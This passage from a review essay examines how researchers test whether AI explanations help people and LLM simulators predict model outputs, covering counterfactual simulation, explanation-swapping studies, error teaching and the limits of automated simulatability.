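Zhu and colleagues found that adding information to a justification made it better at revealing errors, but rewording it or adding statements of confidence didn't. For factual questions they added outside fact-checks, and for mathematics they added comparisons between the displayed solution and alternative ones. When a language model solves the same problem several times and gets different answers, the disagreement is a sign that the displayed answer may be wrong. Showing only one answer hides that sign, which is another way an output can fail to use everything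 the model could provide.

Accuracy alone doesn't measure how easy an answer is to check, since people can verify many answers given enough time. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judge facts that an AI extracted from science news, about 30% of which are wrong. They are given either the original document, three relevant passages from it or a language model's explanation, and the researchers record the accuracy and time of each judgement.

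### Choosing a test for the user's purpose

An explanation can improve one kind of knowledge without improving the others, so researchers should choose a test that measures the knowledge the user needs. The table adds the choice of test to Chen and colleagues' list of users.

| User | What they want to know | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Will this applicant repay? | Outcome test, compared with the officer alone and the model alone |
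| Rejected applicant | What would change the decision, and was it a mistake? | Counterfactual simulation and error prediction |
| Developer | On what kinds of input does the model fail? | Error prediction on new inputs |
| Auditor | Does the model use information that the law forbids? | Detecting a forbidden influence that the researcher knows about |

Unlike the rejected applicant, a patient mostly wants to know the true outcome, in this case whether they are ill.

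Developers of emulation models often know the right answer for every input they inspect, so they can see each error without an explanation. They need to work out how far a fault extends, which requires predicting errors on inputs they haven't seen. Guo and colleagues propose a more direct way to score developers, by the model's accuracy after the developers have repaired it. They would score an auditor looking for a bias in the training data by whether the auditor names the right bias.

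Experimental evidence suggests that different tasks need different explanations, even when all the tasks concern the model's behaviour. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) contrast a rejected loan applicant with a bank employee checking whether the model illegally used gender or race. The applicant may want only the most influential factors, but the employee needs to see even small ones. The researchers tested lists of feature weights with different properties. Faithful weights reproduce the model's behaviour near the given input, sparse ones are zero for most features, and robust ones hardly change between similar inputs.

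Faithfulness and robustness can conflict. Suppose a model's estimate of default risk generally falls as income rises, but with small ups and downs. At some incomes, a faithful weight would indicate that slightly more income raises the estimate. This is true for the next few dollars but would mislead an applicant who expects to earn $10,000 more. A robust weight would follow the general trend.

Nofshin and colleagues first ran the tests on simulated users, small decision trees that learned each task from ten examples. This gave them 17 predictions about which explanations would work better. They then recruited 287 people, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks. Participants judged the health of imaginary aliens, so that prior knowledge would not affect their answers, and the researchers presented the explanations as advice from an alien scientist. Each person studied ten examples and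 answered 30 test questions with the explanations on the screen.

| Task | Best explanations for simulated users | Result for all human participants |
|---|---|---|
| Did the decision depend on a forbidden feature? | Faithful | Faithful ones beat every other kind |
| Will the risk score rise or fall if one input changes? | Robust | Robust ones significantly beat only sparse ones |
| What will the output be? | Faithful or sparse | Faithful ones significantly beat only those that were both sparse and robust |

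Of the 17 predictions, 7 held when all participants were included, and 13 held when only the better-scoring half of each group was. None had a significant result in the opposite direction. The 13 is weaker evidence than it looks, because dropping the low scorers makes each group more uniform and differences easier to detect. The groups were also small, with a median of ten people.

The researchers deliberately chose models for which the properties conflict, and mostly chose test questions on which the simulated users had shown a difference. The study is therefore good evidence that the best explanation can depend on the task, but not that it usually does. Some participants with robust explanations did well at predicting changes by ignoring the explanations and working out the pattern from the examples, so a high score doesn't always come from the explanation's content, even in the group expected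 to do well.

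## Language models as the system and as the test-taker

In most of the experiments so far, the model chose from a few possible answers or gave a number, so it was clear whether a participant had predicted its output. A language model writes text and may answer the same question differently each time, so researchers have had to adapt the simulation test. They have also begun to use language models as test-takers in place of people. This makes it practical to compare thousands of set-ups, but it is unclear how well a model's score reflects what a person would understand.

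### When the output is free text

Suppose a model summarises a document and explains that named people and places matter most. A reader who used this explanation to predict the model's summary of another document would almost certainly write something different, even if the explanation is accurate. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, raise this problem and suggest asking the reader to pick out the model's real summary from among invented ones. (This is a different team from the one behind *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*.) The invented summaries would have to leave out people and places, or the explanation would not help the reader choose.

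Most researchers avoid the difficulty by using questions with a yes-or-no answer or a short phrase copied from a passage. Even then, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, a language model can give different outputs for identical inputs. If it answers "yes" to a question in 80% of runs, nobody can expect to predict a single run correctly more than 80% of the time, however well they know the model. In their study of economic choices, He and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to predict the chatbot's average choice.

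### Inferring the next answer from an explanation

Chen and colleagues used counterfactual simulation, in which only the explanation is free text:

1. The model answers a yes-or-no question and explains its answer.
2. Another language model writes related questions.
3. A person reads the explanation and infers the model's answer to each related question.
4. The researchers put the same questions to the model and compare.

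GPT-4, for example, answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, explaining that most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader of that explanation would expect it to answer "yes" again when asked whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but it answered "no". The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it misled readers about how the model would answer the second question.

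The researchers defined two scores. Let C be the set of related questions for which the explanation lets a person infer an answer. Then

precision = the share of questions in C on which the person's inference matches the model's output;

generality = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of questions in C.

"Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it is relevant to a wider range of questions. The two scores were almost unrelated.

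People often disagree about what an explanation implies. One model's explanation for why a monkey would not outlive a human was that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this revealed how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since it evidently compares lifespans. Others disagreed because the explanation gives no lifespan for turtles. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to infer an answer only if the explanation logically implied one, and to fill gaps with ordinary human knowledge. Filling gaps this way can lower a model's precision even when its answers are consistent with its explanation. For example, if a model's explanation states that omnivores can use chopsticks but the model has not learned that pigs are omnivores, it may answer "no" for pigs.

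On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Precision did not clearly depend on whether the model wrote its reasoning before answering (chain of thought) or justified the answer afterwards (a post-hoc explanation). An explanation's precision had almost no correlation with how convincing people found it.

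These percentages don't show how much people learned from the explanations, because nobody made predictions without seeing an explanation. The models answered 76% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly. If the related questions were about as hard, a reader who ignored the explanation and always gave the true answer would have matched the models about 76% of the time, close to the average precision of 80%.

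One check does show that annotators used the explanations. The researchers took questions the model had answered correctly and made it argue for the opposite answer. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, which would be very unlikely if annotators had been answering from their own knowledge.

The second task, choosing the better of two replies to an online post, is harder to interpret. Precision reached 92% to 93% for GPT-4, but the test-taker was also GPT-4, so it could have matched many of the outputs by giving its own opinion. That would be an extreme case of belief projection, in which the test-taker and the model share the same belief.

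Precision also leaves out every question that the explanation doesn't settle. For StrategyQA, that was about 41% of the questions written using the researchers' preferred method. Hase and Bansal prevented this kind of selection by making participants answer every item.

### Twenty-eight people and two machine judges

Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* added the missing comparison in January 2026. Its 28 participants saw a StrategyQA question, the answer of a "robot" (GPT-4) and a follow-up question. They predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it. Hong and Roth told them not to give their own view of the correct answer.

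Language models wrote some of the follow-up questions. The researchers made the others by changing a question in a specific way, for instance from "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?". Each row of the table except the last covers 100 questions.

| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
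| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changes an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key word | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a quantity word | 82% | 84% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain is about 14 answers in 700, or two percentage points. The margin of error is roughly five points either way, so the explanations may not have helped at all. Participants' confidence still rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

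On the follow-ups that language models had written, people did little better than guessing, even with explanations. Chen and colleagues' annotators got more than 80% on similar questions, partly because they could skip those they couldn't answer from the explanation. If they had guessed on those, they would have scored roughly 69%, still well above the 53% that Hong and Roth's participants averaged. Chen and colleagues had also screened their annotators with an exam, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

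The high scores further down the table don't show much knowledge of GPT-4 either. Many of these follow-ups nearly repeat the first question, and participants wrote that they expected the same answer. Their comments also show that some explanations misled them. After reading that a mail carrier's job was less dangerous than certain others, one participant concluded that the robot would call police work dangerous, a plausible inference that the explanation didn't support.

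Hong and Roth gave the same task to two language models acting as judges, one weaker and one stronger. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 points on average and the stronger judge's by about 15, compared with two points for people. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the judges' averages also cover explanations by two other models. The judges could also apparently decline to answer. Before seeing an explanation, the weaker judge was right on only 40.5% of the follow-ups with added facts, which is worse than guessing, so some of its gain may come from answering more often.

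Hong and Roth also measured how often the judges repeated the model's first answer. Explanations made them do so less, especially when that answer was wrong, by up to 30 points. Hong and Roth count this as a correction, but that confuses predicting the true answer with predicting the model's output. A model that is wrong about one question may also be wrong about a related one, so a judge who expects it to be right next time has moved closer to the truth but not necessarily to the model's output. Only a comparison with the model's actual next answers can show whether repeating the first answer less often improved the judges' predictions of the model.

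### Explanations borrowed from another model

An explanation can help someone predict a model's output because it contains information about the model or about the subject matter. Two studies from 2026 separate these two effects by replacing a model's explanation with one from a different model.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single Wikipedia passage. The models answered with a short phrase or abstained if the passage contained no answer. GPT-5-mini predicted a model's answer to the second question with and without an explanation of its answer to the first. No people took part. The table shows the gain in prediction accuracy from the explanation, in percentage points. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the model's phrase exactly after minor tidying.

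| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Reason written after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential text, rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

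Unlike on StrategyQA, chain of thought was far more useful here than a reason written afterwards. One question was when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded, but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. Without an explanation, the judge predicted that the model would give a date. With the chain of thought, which noted the mismatch, the judge correctly predicted that the model would abstain.

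When the judge used Llama's chain of thought to predict the other two models, the average gain was still 18.2 points. Hong and Roth compare this with the 24.0-point gain for predicting Llama itself, and conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task. A fairer comparison keeps the predicted models the same. When the judge predicted each of the other two models from its own reasoning, the average gain was 20.3 points, so Llama's reasoning was about 90% as useful.

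Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, arrived at a similar proportion with very different material. They gave 18 language models short descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted the answer for a second person who differed in at most two respects. To compare models that were easy to predict with models that were hard, the researchers divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

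normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the normalised gain is 10/30, or a third. Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%, which corresponds to a rise in accuracy of 4 to 11 percentage points.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family. The normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. In all five families, the replacement explanations retained 88% to 95% of the gain. The remaining difference was small but statistically reliable, and the researchers take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack.

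The shared 90% may still describe the model. If two models both rely on chest pain to diagnose heart disease, an explanation by either one is also true of the other. The swap measures how much of an explanation is specific to one model, which is a stricter standard than whether it is true of that model. Still, the swap shows that a gain in simulation scores is weak evidence of insight into a particular model.

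Some explanations also make predictions worse. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. For about 8% of this model's explanations, all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading them.

A model may answer the same question differently each time, which limits how high these scores can go. Mayne and colleagues had two models answer the questions many times and calculated that always predicting the most likely answer would have given a normalised gain of 78% for one model and 91% for the other. Each model's explanations gave a gain of about 35%, so chance variation accounts for only part of the shortfall from 100%.

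### Predicting where a language model will fail

Users often care more about whether a language model will be wrong than about its exact words. Vafa and colleagues found that a model's answers to other questions can mislead people about this. People's own sense of which questions are difficult can also mislead them. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives the example of a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people answered correctly with "lantern", while GPT-4o often answered "torch". Yet systems built on language models had correctly answered more than 90% of the questions in one such quiz competition. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that a model's internal activity before it starts to answer contains information about whether it will succeed, but that the difficulty this information reflects differs systematically from difficulty for people.

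Someone who projects their own difficulties onto the model will therefore expect errors in the wrong places. In 2023 Mozannar and colleagues taught people GPT-3.5's weak spots on exam questions, but this didn't improve their accuracy when they answered with the model's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that the measure was at fault. A user may correctly recognise that the model can't be trusted on a question but still be unable to answer it, and an outcome test records only the wrong answer. When the researchers instead tested how well people anticipated the model's failures, teaching had a positive effect.

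However, the model's errors must follow a pattern worth teaching. Stringham and colleagues describe a group of questions by its coverage (the share of the model's errors that fall in the group) and its error ratio (wrong answers divided by right answers). Among 49 school mathematics skills, GPT-3.5 had five with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which together covered 38% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had one, covering 11%, so a user who had learned that weakness perfectly would still have no warning of the other 89% of its errors.

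A ratio of 0.5 also means the model is right two times out of three. Predicting failure on every question in such a group would be wrong more often than predicting success. The warning is useful only if a mistake is worse than unnecessary caution, as it was in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game. Newer models make fewer mistakes than either of these, so the remaining patterns may be harder to find, and people would have to relearn them with each new version.

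### Replacing the participant

Many of the results above come from LLM simulators, language models that take the place of the human participant. *ConSim*, which Poché and colleagues published in 2025, is a standard procedure for such tests. They designed it for concept-based explanations, which describe a model's internal activity in terms of themes. For a model that guesses people's occupations from their biographies, one such theme might be "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". The procedure resembles the human tests:

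1. The simulator reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the themes that matter for each class.
2. It sees examples with the model's outputs, with or without an explanation of each.
3. It predicts the model's outputs for new texts, without explanations.

The score is the share of outputs that the simulator predicts correctly. Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 variations with GPT-4o-mini for about $7, many more than anyone could run with people. The same method for extracting themes ranked best with three simulators.

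But when the simulator was given the real class names, explanations did not significantly change its scores. The researchers suspected that it was not using the explanations and was instead classifying each biography itself as a surgeon's or a dentist's.

### A score of 0.7 without any explanation

Poché and colleagues tested this suspicion in September 2026 in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, a replication with more datasets, more kinds of explanation and four other simulators. In one condition, the simulator received only the task description and the class names, without examples, model outputs or explanations. It still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

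The model was right on half of the test texts and wrong on the other half, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score only 0.5. Let c be the share of the model's correct outputs that the simulator matches, and e the share of its errors. Then

score = 0.5·c + 0.5·e.

For a score of 0.7, e must equal 1.4 − c. Since c can't exceed 1, the simulator must have matched at least 40% of the model's errors. If it matched only 90% of the correct outputs, it must have matched half of the errors.

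The simulator had no way of learning about those errors, so it must have reached the same wrong answers independently. Shared difficulty also biases balanced tests with people, but the effect is larger here. An ambiguous biography, for example, can mislead both models in the same way. Some of the errors may also be mislabeled examples that the model and the simulator both got right.

On a set of film reviews, the simulators' predictions matched the recorded labels nearly 100% of the time, whatever else they had seen. On a balanced test, this implies a score of about 0.5. The simulators seem to have been solving the task for both the film model and the occupation model, and their scores differed because they shared the occupation model's mistakes but not the film model's. Someone who looked only at the scores might conclude instead that the simulators understood the occupation model and were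 guessing about the film model.

Explanations only slightly improved the scores of three of the four simulators, and their content hardly seemed to matter. For one set of biographies, one method described the dentist class with "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against it, while another used "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", yet both methods had an average score of 0.712. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the model generally lowered its score.

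Poché and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the simulators didn't use the explanations, which may have contained little information the simulators lacked. The explanations helped most clearly on texts labelled with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators did worse without them. This fits the idea that simulators use explanations mainly when their existing knowledge isn't enough.

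### Hiding the names of the classes

*ConSim* already included a possible remedy: replacing class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". Bin Rawshan and colleagues did the same with human participants in their mushroom study. A simulator that isn't told what Class_0 means can't choose it just by recognising a surgeon's biography, so it has to learn from the examples and explanations. With the names replaced, explanations brought a clear gain in the 2025 experiments.

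The replication shows why this gain is hard to interpret. Poché and colleagues added a deliberately useless explanation that only names the predicted class. When the real class names are visible, the explanation is just that the model answered "surgeon" because of the concept "surgeon". When the names are hidden, it reveals that Class_0 means "surgeon", so the simulator can go back to classifying the biographies itself.

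This baseline scored higher than every real explanation method in all the versions of the test with hidden names, although it contained no information about how the model works. It is a form of leakage because it reveals what the hidden names stand for. The simulator can then use its own knowledge to predict the outputs, even though the baseline doesn't reveal the output for any test item.

Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because "teeth" identifies the dentists almost as well as "dentist" does. A good explanation of an occupation model will usually mention such words, so the test can't easily distinguish explanations that describe the model from those that only identify the classes. Made-up classes would avoid this problem, as the artificial curves in Baer and colleagues' experiment did for people.

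The researchers recommend that future tests should:

- include more of the model's errors, since these best distinguish the model's behaviour from the truth;
- include a baseline that only reveals the labels, and expect real explanations to beat it;
- use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report each separately;
- repeat the test often enough for stable results, and report the size of effects as well as their significance;
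- use new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't already solve.

The first recommendation reduces the credit a simulator gets for knowing the truth, but not the credit it gets for sharing the model's mistakes. A simulator that matches 40% of the model's errors on its own would score 0.4 on a test made up entirely of errors, so researchers still need to compare against its score without explanations. Choosing capable simulators also conflicts somewhat with choosing tasks they can't solve. In Hong and Roth's January study, the stronger judge gained only half as much from explanations as the weaker one, because it already predicted more answers without them.

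No simulator in the replication had more than 15 billion parameters or used step-by-step reasoning. Larger models that reason might more faithfully follow the instruction to imitate another model, or they might be even better at solving the task directly. Poché and colleagues don't claim that their findings apply to such models.

### Do simulator scores match human scores?

The case for LLM simulators rests partly on agreement with people. Chen and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. On StrategyQA, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators almost as well (0.49) as they agreed with one another (0.50). On the task of choosing between replies, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with one another (0.30 against 0.27), but people agreed so little on this task that matching them is weak evidence for the simulator.

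This shows that GPT-4 was about as good as another annotator at judging what an explanation implies. It doesn't show that explanations that improve a machine's predictions will also improve a person's. Hong and Roth's January study is more relevant to that question, and its results are discouraging. Their language-model judge gave the same prediction as people only about 60% of the time, both with and without explanations, and the explanations helped the machines far more than they helped people. The worked mathematics solutions in Zhu and colleagues' study likewise helped language models but not students.

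People's starting beliefs may be part of the difficulty. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested whether six language models could reproduce how 391 people in the UK changed their opinions after reading online comments. When given a person's real starting opinion, five of the six models showed no consistent bias in one direction. None could reproduce the starting opinions from a description of the person, and none could rank the comments by how convincing people found them. The study measured opinions about discussion topics rather than predictions about a classifier, but a researcher who uses simulators to choose between explanations needs a similar ranking of those explanations.

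The *ConSim* paper cites earlier work in which language models and people led to similar conclusions, but acknowledges that there is "no actual proof" that people would rank its explanation methods the same way. Hong and Roth's June study also leaves open how its results relate to human understanding. Agreement among simulators can't show that people would give similar results. Three of the four simulators in the replication made the same prediction about 85% of the time, as one would expect if they were all solving the task directly.

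A convincing test would give people and simulators the same items and several kinds of explanation, and check whether the same explanations helped both. It would need enough people to detect gains of a few points, an expense that simulators are meant to avoid. But researchers would need to test people on only a sample of the conditions, and could use simulators for the rest if the two rankings of explanations agreed.

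Mayne and colleagues use language models to measure how much predictive information an explanation contains, so their main claim doesn't need this evidence. If a model predicts better after reading an explanation, the explanation contains such information. That doesn't show that a person could find and use it. People who looked at BagNet's heat maps, for example, missed an answer that was plainly visible.
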